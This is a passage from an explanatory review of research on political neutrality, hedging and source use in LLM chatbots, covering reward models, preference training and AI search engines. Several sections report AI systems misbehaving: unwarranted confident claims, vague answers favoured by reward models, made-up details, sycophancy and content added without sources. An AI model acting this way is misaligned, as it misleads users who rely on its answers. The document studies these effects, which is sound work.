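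When the prompt's wording didn't judge the proposal, most of GPT's texts were neutral or ambivalent on 77 of the 107 proposals. The figure was 43 for Gemini, 31 for Claude, 22 for Mistral, 11 for DeepSeek and 9 for Grok. All six models received the same prompts with no documents attached, so source balance can't explain these differences. Parametric knowledge is also an unlikely explanation if developers train on similar text. Later training and developers' instructions are therefore the most likely causes. In Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026), Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, says most of the companies seem to aim for fairly neutral and inoffensive texts.

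GPT usually took a side when told to. On average, 83% of its texts supported the proposal when the prompt described it as a good idea, and 98% opposed it when the prompt described it as a bad idea. Its neutrality is therefore a default that an instruction can override. The default seems fairly strong, because even the supposedly neutral prompts leaned towards support, including one for an argumentative essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro".

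The neutral category includes descriptive and unclear texts as well as roughly balanced ones, so we can't tell from the figures how many of GPT's neutral texts set out both cases. Human coders also hadn't finished checking the automatic labels when the researchers published their results.

Averages can make one-sided texts look balanced. Bruinsma and colleagues score texts from -2 to +2. On whether Sweden should introduce a third legal gender, Grok wrote 12 texts in support, 25 neutral ones and 37 in opposition. The average score was -0.46, not far from the middle, although two-thirds of the texts took a side.

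The same caution applies to the claim that five of the six chatbots stay in the political middle ground. DeepSeek is one of the five, but most of its texts on 38 proposals gave only arguments in favour. The proposals point in different political directions, so a model can write one-sided texts and still end up in the middle of the party system overall.

### Neutral wording that leans

A text can also lean without stating an opinion. Phan and colleagues list 38 techniques that can slant a text while it appears objective. Several of them are common in balanced answers:

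- *Vague sourcing* credits a view to "experts" or "many people" without naming anyone.
- *Unequal source labels* make one side more credible, for example by citing a "respected analyst" for one view and a "partisan blogger" for the other.
- *Uneven hedging* adds "arguably" or "may" to one side's facts and states the other side's flatly.
- *Undercutting* puts one side's point before a "but" or "although" and the other side's after it. "Free tuition would widen access, although it would cost billions" leaves a different impression from "Free tuition would cost billions, although it would widen access."

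Each choice of wording can be defended when a sentence is read alone, so the lean becomes visible only when someone compares many answers about opposing subjects. Phan and colleagues made this comparison and found that no model from a major developer scored above 47.4% for sentiment consistency. GPT-5.5 scored 38.0%.

These low scores partly reflect a strict test. The grader had a long list of faults to look for, and some of the paired subjects aren't close counterparts, such as empathy and logic, which a fair writer might well describe differently.

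Uneven hedging can come from an answer's source rather than from the model. If a report on student debt says that free tuition "may" reduce it, a faithful summary will say "may" too. To find out whether the model added the hedge, a tester has to compare the answer with its source.

### A sample answer, marked up

The table marks up an invented answer to the question of whether university should be free. "Some argue" counts as both a hedge and an attribution because it credits a claim to other people and limits the support for it.

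| Sentence | Hedges | Attributed claims | Distinct arguments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether university should be free is a complex question. | None | None | None |
| Some argue that free tuition could reduce student debt. | "some argue", "could" | "some", unnamed | For: less debt |
| Many experts believe that it may also open education to more people. | "may" | "many experts", unnamed | For: wider access |
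| Critics say that it would cost taxpayers billions. | None | "critics", unnamed | Against: cost |
| The right policy may depend on a country's priorities. | "may depend" | None | None |

The answer contains four hedges, three attributed claims and three distinct arguments. None of the attributions names a person or document that a reader could check. The labels are also unequal, since the answer calls supporters of free tuition "many experts" and opponents only "critics".

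To calculate coverage, we need a list of the arguments the answer could have included. The two short cases in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* contain five arguments in total. The sample answer leaves out two of these, the possible benefit to the economy and the money spent on students who never finish, so its coverage is three out of five, or 60%.

Without the hedges and attributions, the answer can be reduced to one sentence: "Free tuition would reduce student debt and open education to more people, but it would cost taxpayers billions." The shorter version still has 60% coverage, but a grader that looks for hedging language would probably give it a lower score for opposing perspectives.

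## What preference training does to tone

Many people believe that RLHF makes chatbots hedge. If they're right, training alone could produce a balanced tone, and the retrieved documents might have little to do with it. One reward model gave its lowest scores to answers expressing doubt, while others gave higher scores to vague answers. These findings seem to conflict mostly because the studies tested different kinds of wording and used different raters.

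### How a mild preference becomes a strong habit

Suppose that raters slightly prefer hedged wording, and that a reward model learns to score a hedged answer 0.5 points above an unhedged one that is otherwise just as good. The *Bradley-Terry model*, the usual formula for turning scores into predicted choices, gives the probability that a rater picks the hedged answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.5)) ≈ 0.62.

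Hedged wording therefore wins 62% of comparisons. Someone reading through a few dozen of them might not notice any preference at all.

Training then maximises the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is a coefficient β multiplied by the *KL divergence*, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. If the starting model hedges with probability q, training looks for the new probability p that maximises

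0.5p − β [p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))].

Setting the derivative to zero gives

p/(1 − p) = q/(1 − q) × e^(0.5/β).

Training multiplies the odds of hedging by e^(0.5/β), which is e^5, or about 148, when β = 0.1. A model that hedged in 10% of its answers before training (odds of 1 to 9) would hedge in about 94% of them afterward (odds of about 16.5 to 1).

These numbers are illustrative and depend heavily on β. With β = 0.5, the same reward bonus raises the rate from 10% to only 23%. Developers also usually stop training before it reaches the optimum. The direction of the preference matters as much as its size. With β = 0.1, a penalty of 0.5 instead of a bonus would reduce hedging from 10% to less than 0.1%. The formula also applies to DPO, because Rafailov and colleagues derived that method from the same objective.

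The bonus in this example depends on the wording and not on the retrieved documents, so it can make hedging much less informative. Suppose the starting model hedges in 10% of its answers when the documents agree and in 40% when they disagree. The same multiplier of 148 raises these rates to 94% and 99%. Hedging was four times as likely when the documents disagreed, and now it is only 1.05 times as likely. The raters caused this unintentionally by slightly preferring measured answers to blunt ones.

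Raters who could see the documents might reward hedging only when the documents disagreed. If hedging earned a bonus of 0.5 in those cases and a penalty of 0.5 in the others, training would lead the model to hedge 99% of the time when the documents disagreed and less than 0.1% of the time when they didn't. So preference training doesn't have to disconnect tone from evidence, but it probably will when raters see only the answer.

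### Doubt about facts

The strongest evidence against the common belief comes from questions with one right answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (Zhou, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) tested how a public reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source chatbot project, scored three kinds of response to questions about countries' capitals. Plain statements ("It's Nouakchott") scored 4.03 on average, responses with *strengtheners*, such as "I'm 100% certain", scored 0.82, and responses with *weakeners*, such as "I'm not sure, maybe", scored -1.86.

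If we treat these as Bradley-Terry scores, the gap between plain and weakened statements implies that a rater would choose the plain one 99.7% of the time. Real raters had a much milder preference, since weakeners appeared in 5.02% of the rejected texts and 4.47% of the preferred ones in the comparison data used to train the reward model. The gap in scores may have been exaggerated because the test responses were very short phrases, unlike most chatbot answers. Still, the reward model seems to have learned a large penalty for expressing uncertainty from raters' slight preference against it.

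Zhou and colleagues also asked GPT-3 models from different stages of training to answer exam questions and express how certain they were. The pretrained version and a version with supervised training both used more phrases expressing uncertainty than certainty, while the RLHF version did the opposite. Llama 2 showed a similar reversal between its pretrained and chat versions. In a related test, nine chat models were not asked to express certainty, and only about 5% of their answers included either kind of phrase.

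A separate experiment suggests why raters might dislike doubt. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the beginnings of answers to hard trivia questions and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. People chose to rely on plain and strengthened statements nearly 90% of the time, but chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time after a weakener. An answer that people have to check is less useful to them, so raters may prefer a confident one even when the model has no good grounds for its confidence. The chat models were wrong in 47% of the answers where they used strengtheners.

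These models date from 2023, so the results don't show how current reward models score expressions of doubt. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) review later work with similar findings, including a study by Leng and colleagues that found a bias towards high-certainty answers in both a reward model and a model trained with DPO. They also cite a March 2025 test in which the *Columbia Journalism Review* asked chatbots to identify news articles from excerpts. ChatGPT was wrong 67% of the time, used phrases such as "it's possible" in only 7.5% of its responses, and never declined to answer.

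The confident style may begin before preference training. Ulmer and colleagues counted markers in 10,000 examples from each of four public instruction-tuning datasets, and strengtheners outnumbered weakeners in every dataset except Tülu 3. This evidence is fairly weak because most of the markers in three of the datasets were neutral or ambiguous.

A chatbot trained this way could be overconfident about facts and still sound balanced on policy. The sentence "Supporters say that free tuition would reduce debt, and critics say that it would cost billions" describes a disagreement without expressing any doubt. There is no obvious reason why a reward model that gives low scores to "I'm not sure, maybe" would also give this sentence a low score.

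### Vague answers

An answer can also avoid commitment by staying general. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with two answers about the benefits of exercise. The specific one explains that exercise reduces visceral fat, which lowers inflammation and the risk of diabetes. The vague one mentions weight, body composition, health and well-being without explaining any of them. Neither contains a hedge such as "may", so counting hedging words would make them look equally direct.

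To test how reward models respond to vagueness, Bharadwaj and colleagues took 100 questions, mostly about research on language technology, and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to each to cover more aspects in less depth. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the vague version into a specific one of about the same length. Because both versions were rewrites, any difference in their scores was less likely to be a side effect of rewriting.

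Four reward models scored the vague version higher in about 61% of pairs on average. They disagreed with the majority of human raters in more than half of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, used as automated judges, also chose vague answers much more often than people did.

The human ratings in this comparison are weaker evidence than they seem. The questions needed expert knowledge, so three of the researchers served as the raters for this part of the study. They had also chosen questions for which a vague answer would be a clear flaw. Someone who asks whether university should be free may well want a broad overview, so we can't assume that people would dislike one.

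Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague claims may do well because they're harder to prove false. Raters who mark down errors but don't give credit for detail would then favour vague answers without meaning to. On a contested question, rewarding breadth without depth would encourage answers that sound balanced but have low coverage, such as one that mentions cost, access and fairness without explaining any of them.

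The researchers reduced the effect by adding 1,000 comparisons in which the rejected answer was deliberately vague, then retraining the reward models. The share of pairs in which the vague version scored higher fell by about 30 percentage points, and disagreement with the human raters fell by about 23. The reward for vagueness therefore came at least partly from the training data, and a developer who looks for it can remove much of it.

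### Hedges in automatically labelled data

Developers increasingly use AI models instead of people to compare answers. Liang, Hartvigsen and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders*, examined how this affects hedging in image descriptions. They used a public dataset of answers rated by GPT-4V, an older OpenAI model that can read images. They kept only pairs whose word counts differed by at most 15%, so that length would not distort the comparison.

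GPT-4V's preferred answers contained 2,664 hedges, 1.48 times as many as the 1,794 in the rejected answers. The share of answers with at least one hedge differed much less, at 60.6% for preferred answers and 55.5% for rejected ones. Among answers with any hedges, the preferred ones therefore contained more hedges on average.

Liang and colleagues then used DPO to train a small open model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, on ratings of this kind. The trained model produced 2.3 times as many hedges across three sets of test questions. On one set, the share of answers with a hedge rose from 11% to 55%. This is about a tenfold increase in the odds, far below the factor of 148 in the earlier calculation, but still large given that the ratings favoured hedging only slightly. The counts aren't adjusted for answer length, so longer answers may explain some of the increase.

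GPT-4V might have rated hedged answers higher because they were more accurate. Liang and colleagues tested whether wording alone can raise a score by changing only the style of 96 answers. "There is a dog", for example, would become "There appears to be a dog". Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash all scored the edited answers slightly higher, by 0.17 to 0.20 points on average. However, the edits also added a formal opening ("Based on the visual information in the image") and a filler sentence at the end, so we can't tell how much of the increase came from the hedges.

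A second set of labels gives clearer evidence that the choice of rater matters. Liang and colleagues developed an automatic score for how well an answer matches the image, based on activity inside the model. When they used this score to choose the preferred answers, the preferred and rejected answers contained almost the same number of hedges (a ratio of 1.02), whereas GPT-4V's general rating favoured hedging.

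All of these questions were about what an image shows. The list of hedges also included words such as "indicating" and "suggesting", which often introduce an inference ("She is smiling, suggesting that she is happy") without expressing doubt. The study shows that preference training can increase cautious wording when the ratings favour it, but not how often this happens with policy questions.

### Why the findings differ

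The three studies tested different things, as the table shows.

| Study | Wording tested | Questions | Source of the ratings | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou and colleagues | Doubt about a fact | Capital cities | Reward model trained mostly on human comparisons | Large penalty for doubt |
| Bharadwaj and colleagues | Vagueness | Mostly language-technology research | Four reward models trained on a mix of public datasets | Vague version scored higher in about 61% of pairs |
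| Liang and colleagues | Cautious description | Images | GPT-4V | 1.48 times as many hedges in preferred answers |

The studies can't establish that people dislike hedging and AI judges like it, because they also differ in the type of question, the kind of wording and the age of the models. Human raters can favour hedging too. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this of their labelers, whom they had told to reward epistemic humility. Written instructions to raters may matter as much as whether the raters are human.

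None of the three studies tested neutrality between values, which is what people usually mean when they say a chatbot sounds balanced. The approval ratings that Stray and colleagues collected provide some indirect evidence.

If a developer averaged the ratings of equal numbers of liberals and conservatives, the figures reported earlier would give 0.61 for an answer arguing the liberal side and about 0.69 for a two-sided answer, even though each group slightly prefers an answer on its own side. A reward model trained on such ratings would learn to reward neutrality, and the chatbot would sound neutral with everyone. This is a prediction, since the ratings in that study measured approval and weren't used to train a model, but it only requires that the raters have mixed politics.

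If more than about 78% of the raters were on one side, the same averages would favour one-sided answers. The political make-up of a rating team could therefore determine whether training rewards balance on a contested issue. This training can also produce sycophancy if the prompts reveal the user's side.

Preference training can make a model less likely to express doubt about a fact but more likely to present both sides of a dispute over values. A tester who counts every "may" and "some argue" as hedging could therefore find an increase, a decrease or no change, depending on the questions asked.

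### Neutrality that developers train on purpose

Balanced answers can come from deliberate design as well as from raters' tastes, because developers also write down how they want models to handle contested questions. In its post on political bias, Anthropic says it uses reinforcement learning to reward answers that fit a set of character traits. One trait is to answer so that no one could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to be reticent about personal opinions on controversial political topics, as many professionals are with the public.

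Under Anthropic's constitution, which the company uses in training, Claude should by default offer balanced information on contested questions, use neutral terms and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly directs the company's models to describe significant views fairly and give them attention according to how much support they have.

Both companies reject false balance. Anthropic wants Claude to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, even if some people won't like it. If training achieved exactly what these documents describe, a balanced answer would be good evidence that a question was contested. But the people or models rating the answers have to judge which questions are contested. If they treat a settled question as contested, training will reward neutrality on it.

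*Improving Neutral Point-of-View Generation with Data- and Parameter-Efficient RL* (Hoffmann, Ahlheim and colleagues, 2025) shows that deliberately training a model to be neutral takes little data. Four writers produced 300 pairs of questions and answers on 89 topics that are controversial in the United States. Some answers were neutral and others took a side. Annotators rated each answer's neutrality from 0 to 5, and the researchers counted an average of 3 or more as neutral.

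One topic was whether to lower the legal drinking age. An answer complaining that 18-year-olds can join the army but can't drink scored 0. A simple answer beginning with "There are two main points of view" scored 4. The highest-scoring of the four published examples, at 4.33, explained how alcohol might affect brain development and weighed this against the rights people gain at 18.

The researchers started with an instruction-tuned model of about 20 billion parameters. They first trained it to imitate the 132 best answers, then trained a reward model on all 300 ratings and used it for reinforcement learning. In both steps they adjusted only a few million added parameters. The table shows results for new questions on the original 89 topics, as judged by a larger model.

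| Version | Neutral | Has supporting details | Oversimplifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 40% | 56% | 37% |
| Starting model with a written instruction to be neutral | 81% | 37% | 58% |
| After imitating 132 good answers | 92% | 51% | 37% |
| After imitation and reinforcement learning | 94% | 69% | 12% |

The instruction alone doubled the share of neutral answers but made them less detailed and more simplistic. Anthropic's public instructions had a similar effect when Phan and colleagues tested them on Claude, improving the tone but weakening the content.

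Most of the gain in neutrality came from imitation. Reinforcement learning then mainly improved detail and reduced oversimplification. When Hoffmann and colleagues skipped the imitation step and used reinforcement learning alone, only 49% of answers were neutral. Comparing a pretrained model with a finished chatbot can't separate the effects of these steps, so we should be careful about crediting a chatbot's neutrality to RLHF in particular.

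The habit also extended to 30 topics that weren't in the training data, where neutral answers rose from 43% to 94%. A developer can therefore train a general habit of neutrality without an example for every controversy.

The added detail could easily mislead someone trying to judge where an answer came from, because specific facts on both sides can make it look well sourced. The writers had used reliable sources for the training answers, but the trained model answered new questions without any documents. One of its answers stated that 18 states had laws against partisan gerrymandering as of 2023. Hoffmann and colleagues warn that the model can make up details, and they didn't check whether the supporting details they measured were true.

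Their definition of neutrality also leaves room for false balance. They adapted it from Wikipedia's policy but deliberately didn't rank scientific arguments above emotional or spiritual ones, so peer-reviewed studies can get the same weight as widely held moral views. That seems reasonable for a question such as whether to lower the drinking age, which depends partly on how people value freedom and safety. It would be misleading for a question such as whether vaccines cause autism. The researchers don't claim to have found the right definition, and they leave open how a developer should choose which perspectives to include.

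### Models before and after alignment

Researchers can see what training changed in a chatbot by comparing it with the pretrained model it came from. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, giving both versions the same 84 unfinished sentences about political issues, historical events, science and everyday matters.

The pretrained model often took a side, though not always the same one. When given "Abortion access in America should be," it called access a right, and when given "Medicare for All would," it called the policy a disaster. It completed a sentence about the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, in the foundation's own voice. The aligned version called abortion "a complex and sensitive topic" and began to list arguments on each side. It described the Medicare proposal and the foundation without endorsing or attacking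 them. According to Tam, its answers to all 84 prompts were neutral. Lake and colleagues found the same change in Llama 2, whose answers went from presenting one side to presenting both.

Tam also looked for a change inside the model. In earlier work, Tam had used 190,491 tweets by members of Congress to train a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity. The probe gave positive scores to Republican text and negative scores to Democratic text. Across the 84 prompts, the pretrained model's scores ranged from -0.5 to 1.253, while the aligned model's ranged only from -0.011 to 0.388.

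The narrower range shows that the aligned model responded more uniformly on this scale, but it isn't a direct measure of reduced partisanship. Tam trained the probe on the aligned model, so it may not measure the same thing in the pretrained one. Tam acknowledges this and doesn't treat the pretrained model's scores as proof of a party leaning.

Part of the uniformity seems to come from style. Tam broke the internal activity down into thousands of components and examined which tweets activated each one most. One component, which responded to a formal format with numbered points, statistics and named sources, contributed most to the aligned model's score on 83 of the 84 prompts. Five other components responded to recognisable partisan content, such as attacks on President Biden. None of the five was active in the aligned model on any prompt, although some were occasionally active in the pretrained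 model.

The aligned model still encoded partisanship, since the probe could separate Democratic from Republican tweets very well using its internal activity. Artificially strengthening partisan signals inside the models changed the pretrained model's political text but left the aligned model's text balanced. Tam concludes that alignment disconnected partisan knowledge from the output without removing it. This is a reasonable reading of one small model, and it would explain how a chatbot can contain every argument on an issue and still not take a side.

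The tone also changed on the one non-political prompt that Tam used as a control. Asked to complete a sentence about the best way to cook a steak, the pretrained model recommended searing the meat and finishing it in the oven. The aligned model first called it "a matter of personal preference", then listed several methods. Tam considers the two answers similar, and the cooking advice is similar. But the aligned model's opening resembles its answers to political questions, as we would expect if hedging had spread beyond politics. One prompt is too little to establish this, especially since people do disagree about how to cook steak.

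A larger comparison found a smaller shift towards neutrality. In *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) showed models posts by politicians from many countries and asked, in five wordings, for the model's own view. The model had to choose between "support", "oppose", "neutral" and "not sure". The table gives the share of neutral replies from three models before and after instruction tuning.

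| Model | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 3.1% | 22.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 11.4% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 5.1% | 16.2% |

Neutral replies became more common in all three, and Osman and colleagues suggest this may be because developers tried to encourage political neutrality. Alternatively, pretrained models may be worse at choosing from a list of options. Llama's 0% could mean that it almost never preferred neutrality, or that it tended to repeat one of the other labels regardless of the post.

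The aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B was neutral every time in Tam's test, but only 11.4% of the time in Osman and colleagues' test. The multiple-choice format allowed neutral answers, so it can't fully explain the difference. Tam let the model complete a sentence about a topic, whereas Osman and colleagues showed it somebody's post and asked whether it agreed. Many of the posts also took positions that are easy to support or oppose, such as condemning political violence.

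After instruction tuning, Gemma's replies also varied more with small changes in wording, and agreement across the five wordings fell from 60.8% to 49.5%. When the researchers left out "neutral" and "not sure", agreement barely changed, from 67.8% to 68.2%. The tuned model often gave a neutral reply to one wording and took a side in response to another. Neutral replies can therefore be common but still depend on the wording, so a tester who uses only one wording may seriously misjudge how strong the habit is.

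The models in these comparisons had between 8 and 14 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading chatbots are likely to have. The results also can't isolate the effect of RLHF. Meta trained Llama 3.1 with example answers, selection of its best outputs and DPO, and used no reinforcement learning. Preference training may have caused most of the change or only some of it.

Neither study gave the models any documents to read, so disagreement among retrieved sources can't explain the neutral replies. Training was enough to produce them. The studies don't show whether the trained models would have stayed neutral after reading ten pages that all supported one side.

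## Comparing answers with the sources available

A tester can begin by studying real systems without changing their inputs. For each question, the tester scores the answer and the documents available to the system on the same stance scale, then checks whether the scores are correlated, as the source explanation predicts. Questions on which nearly all the documents agree are the most informative, because disagreement among the documents can't explain a balanced answer.

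The comparison depends on which documents the tester uses. For the tuition question, the tester could use the hundred pages a search engine would return, the dozen passages in the model's input, or the four pages the answer cites. Source balance concerns the passages in the input, but outsiders usually can't see those, so most studies use search results or citations.

A match between answers and documents doesn't prove that the documents shaped the answers. Pretraining text and search results both come largely from the web, so a model that retrieves no search results can still give answers that match them.

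### Two language models and two search engines

Chowdhury, Hristidis and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing the Subjective Opinions and Justifications of LLMs and Web Search Engines*, compared LLM answers with web search results for 544 questions. Debate questions, such as whether free university education benefits a state's economy, made up 250 of them. The other 294 came from American opinion surveys on subjects such as privacy and health. The researchers collected up to 100 results per question from each of Google and Bing, about 98,500 documents in all. Llama 3.1 8B labelled each document as supporting, opposing or neutral and had to quote a passage that justified the label.

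They then put the questions to small versions of ChatGPT and Gemini (GPT-4.1 nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite). Each question had ten wordings, five of them negated, as in "Is free university education not beneficial to the state's economy?" The models had to reply "Support", "Neutral" or "Oppose" and add a brief explanation. The researchers scored the replies as +1, 0 or -1, reversed the signs for negated wordings, and averaged the ten scores. They also averaged the documents' stances for each question, and calculated how strongly each pair of systems correlated across questions.

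| Pair | Debate questions | Survey questions |
|---|---|---|
| Google and Bing | 0.85 | 0.81 |
| ChatGPT and Gemini | About 0.75 | About 0.75 |
| Google and ChatGPT | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Google and Gemini | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Bing and ChatGPT | 0.34 | 0.45 |
| Bing and Gemini | 0.34 | 0.47 |

The search engines agreed closely with each other, and so did the models, but the models agreed only loosely with the web. Chowdhury and colleagues conclude that models often take more balanced stances even when the web leans strongly to one side. They think alignment training, including RLHF, is the likely reason.

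The reasons given for the stances also differed. Web pages combined factual claims with practical and moral arguments, while the models' explanations were overwhelmingly factual. The models may have been trained to answer this way, but length could also explain the difference, because they wrote one brief explanation at a time and a full web page has more room for different kinds of argument.

### Does training explain the gap?

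The correlations can't show that the models were more balanced than the web. Suppose the pages on three questions score -0.8, 0 and +0.8, and a model scores -0.1, 0 and +0.1. The model is nearly neutral on all three, but the correlation is 1. A model that took a firm side on every question, often against the majority of pages, would have a low correlation without being balanced. Chowdhury and colleagues don't report the models' average stances or how often they replied "Neutral". The share of neutral replies on questions where nearly all the pages took one side would be more useful, and someone could calculate it from the data they released.

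Neither model had a search tool, so none of the 98,500 documents were in its input, and the study doesn't show how a chatbot treats documents it has retrieved. But it provides a baseline, because the models reached correlations of 0.34 to 0.47 with the web using only what they had learned in training. If a chatbot with search had a correlation of 0.4 on similar questions, this wouldn't be evidence that it had used its search results.

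The models also handled negation badly. A model that replies "Support" to all ten wordings contradicts itself, but its five scores of +1 and five of -1 average to 0, so it looks neutral. Among the debate questions where ChatGPT supported the original version, it also mostly supported the negated version more than a third of the time. For survey questions, the figure was about a quarter. Gemini made this mistake much less often, and larger models would probably do better than either. Llama wrote the negated questions, and Chowdhury and colleagues acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may come from its wording.

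Random errors in the scores probably explain only a little of the gap. Such errors lower a correlation, and the standard correction divides it by the square root of the product of the two scores' reliabilities. If we use the agreement within each pair as a rough estimate of reliability, a correlation of 0.40 becomes

0.40 / √(0.75 × 0.85) ≈ 0.50.

This correction doesn't remove errors that the models share. Both received the same ten wordings, so a confusing negation could have made them agree more with each other and less with the web.

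Even if the gap is real, preference training may not be the cause. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues found that different developers' pretraining collections contained very similar stances, which could make models agree before any alignment. Chowdhury and colleagues didn't test pretrained models, so the comparisons of Llama before and after alignment are better evidence about training. The one-word format also doesn't measure coverage.

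### Answers from systems that search

Systems with search sometimes give one-sided answers when their sources are divided. *Characterizing Web Search in The Age of Generative AI* tested five generative search engines on questions that can be answered affirmatively, negatively or with a mix of both. Their answers were 55% affirmative, 19% negative and 26% mixed, but Google's top ten results all fell into the same category for only 16% of the questions. A strong tendency to present both sides would have produced many more mixed answers.

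But many of these questions, such as whether the Spanish province of Soria borders Navarre, had a correct answer, so giving one answer is right even if some pages are vague. The 16% figure also exaggerates the disagreement, because even one mixed result alongside nine affirmative ones counted as disagreement.

When the researchers repeated each question five minutes later, 9% to 27% of answers changed label, depending on the system, even though the models' randomness was set to zero where the researchers could control it. Google's AI Overview, the generated summary above its search results, first said that Soria doesn't border Navarre and then that it does. A tester should therefore collect several answers to each question, or this variation may look like an effect of the documents.

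Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, used 1,000 debate questions, including whether to restrict meat consumption to reduce global warming. They found that 33.4% of AI Overviews began with a yes or no, compared with 5.6% of answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash with search. An answer that begins with "yes" can still explain both sides, so these figures don't measure the balance of the whole answer. But the difference is large for two Google products that both use Gemini models.

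The two products' answers might differ because their sources do. Of all the pages the two returned for a debate question, on average only 10% appeared in both lists. The answers may also differ because Google designed AI Overviews to answer quickly at the top of a results page. To separate these explanations, a tester would have to change only the documents, as Yang and colleagues did.

### Hedging with and without search

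*Answer Bubbles* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) compared the wording of answers to 11,000 real Google queries, 1,000 on each of 11 topics. The answers came from GPT-4o mini, with and without web search, and from Google's AI Overviews. A program counted words from fixed lists, such as "maybe" and "perhaps" for tentative language and "always" and "never" for certainty.

| | GPT-4o mini without search | GPT-4o mini with search | Google AI Overviews |
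|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 87 | 140 | 83 |
| Tentative words | 2.5% | 1.5% | 1.0% |
| Certainty words | 1.0% | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| Ratio of certainty to tentative words | 0.39 | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| Approximate tentative words per answer | 2.2 | 2.1 | 0.8 |

Tentative language was 40% less common with search and 60% less common in AI Overviews. Huang and colleagues describe this as removing hedges while preserving confidence. Certainty words also became less common, but by a smaller amount, about 30% and 50%, so the ratio of certainty words to tentative words rose.

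This suggests that GPT-4o mini hedges partly by default when it has no documents. If its hedging were completely fixed, search shouldn't have changed the rate. But the model may also have had good reason to hedge without search, because it was less likely to know the answer. To distinguish a default from justified doubt, we'd need to know whether the hedged answers were wrong more often.

The effect of search looks much smaller in the last row of the table, which multiplies average length by the rate of tentative words. GPT-4o mini used about two tentative words per answer with or without search, but its answers were longer with search, so the rate was lower. The fall for AI Overviews isn't due to length, but they use a different model. Google also generated them for only 57.8% of the queries, and may have left out some where a cautious answer was most appropriate.

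The queries were mostly factual, so the study tells us more about doubt than about neutrality between values. Search could affect neutrality quite differently.

### Cited pages that answers barely use

An answer can cite varied sources but rely on only a few of them. Huang and colleagues tested this with 1,100 queries per system. They divided each answer into factual statements and the cited pages into passages of about 100 words, then used another model to estimate how likely each passage was to support each statement. They averaged these estimates for each page and compared the result with the average for all the pages cited in the same answer. The table shows the differences in percentage points.

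| Type of cited page | GPT-4o mini with search | Google AI Overviews |
|---|---|---|
| Under 200 words | -13.4 | -17.7 |
| Over 800 words | +3.9 | +4.6 |
| Wikipedia | +2.6 | +5.4 |
| Government | -4.2 | -3.5 |
| Highly subjective | -2.3 | -3.2 |
| Negative in sentiment | No clear difference | -13.8 |
| Forums and social media | Almost never cited | -22.1 |

An AI Overview on tuition might cite a Wikipedia article, a government report and two forum threads by graduates in debt. On these figures, its text would probably contain much more from Wikipedia than from the graduates, despite the varied citations. If one side of a debate appears mostly in short posts and personal accounts, an answer can lean the other way even though it cites both. Negative sentiment isn't the same as opposition, however, since an angry page about student debt may well support free tuition.

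These scores measure agreement between pages and answers, so they can't show whether the citations are faithful. Huang and colleagues also didn't have people check this part of the automatic scoring.

Content that isn't in the documents is easier to identify. In *Navigating the Shift*, Chen, Wang and colleagues gave GPT-4o retrieved excerpts and asked it to rank well-known products, such as the best SUVs. On average, 16% of the names in its rankings didn't occur in any of the excerpts. Cadillac and Infiniti, for example, often appeared without support. The model had most likely added these names from what it learned in training.

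A tester could do the same with arguments by listing those in an answer about tuition and marking any that appear in none of the documents. The marked arguments probably came from training. The others could have come from the documents, training or both, so this method gives only a minimum for what training contributed.

### Counting domains and counting stances

The simplest measure of source variety is *richness*, the number of different web domains that a system cites. It gives no indication of whether the system uses them equally. *Evenness* measures this, usually with *Pielou's J*:

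J = H / ln S, where H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ.

Here S is the number of domains and pᵢ is domain i's share of the citations. J is 1 if every domain has the same share and approaches 0 if one domain has nearly all the citations.

Suppose an answer cites ten pages from four domains, with seven from one newspaper and one from each of the others. The shares are 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, so the Shannon entropy H is about 0.94. Dividing H by ln 4, which is about 1.39, gives an evenness J of about 0.68. An answer with five pages from each of two domains has a J of 1, even though it uses half as many domains. Anyone reporting evenness should therefore also report richness, the number of domains.

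In *WILDSEEK*, Ceron, Baumann and colleagues (2026) calculated both for three models with web search. On questions that call for judgment or interpretation, GPT-5.4 retrieved pages from 1,338 domains and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 10,033. Their J values were much closer, at 0.877 and 0.909. The domain count and J can be combined as e^H, the number of equally used domains that would give the same H. This is about 550 for GPT-5.4 and 4,300 for Claude, so Claude's sources were far more varied than J alone would suggest.

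Those figures combine sources from all of a model's answers, and a single answer may have very few. *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2025) compared six AI search engines with Google and Bing on 55,936 queries. Of the domains the AI engines cited, 37% didn't appear in Google's or Bing's results. The AI engines also spread their citations slightly more evenly across domains. But on average they cited only 4.3 pages from 3.4 domains per answer, while Google and Bing returned 10.3 pages from 7.3 domains.

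Grok had the most even spread of domains overall, but 82% of its answers cited no website. Gemini cited none in 38% of its answers. Zhang and colleagues counted only the citations that users see, so a system may have read pages it did not cite.

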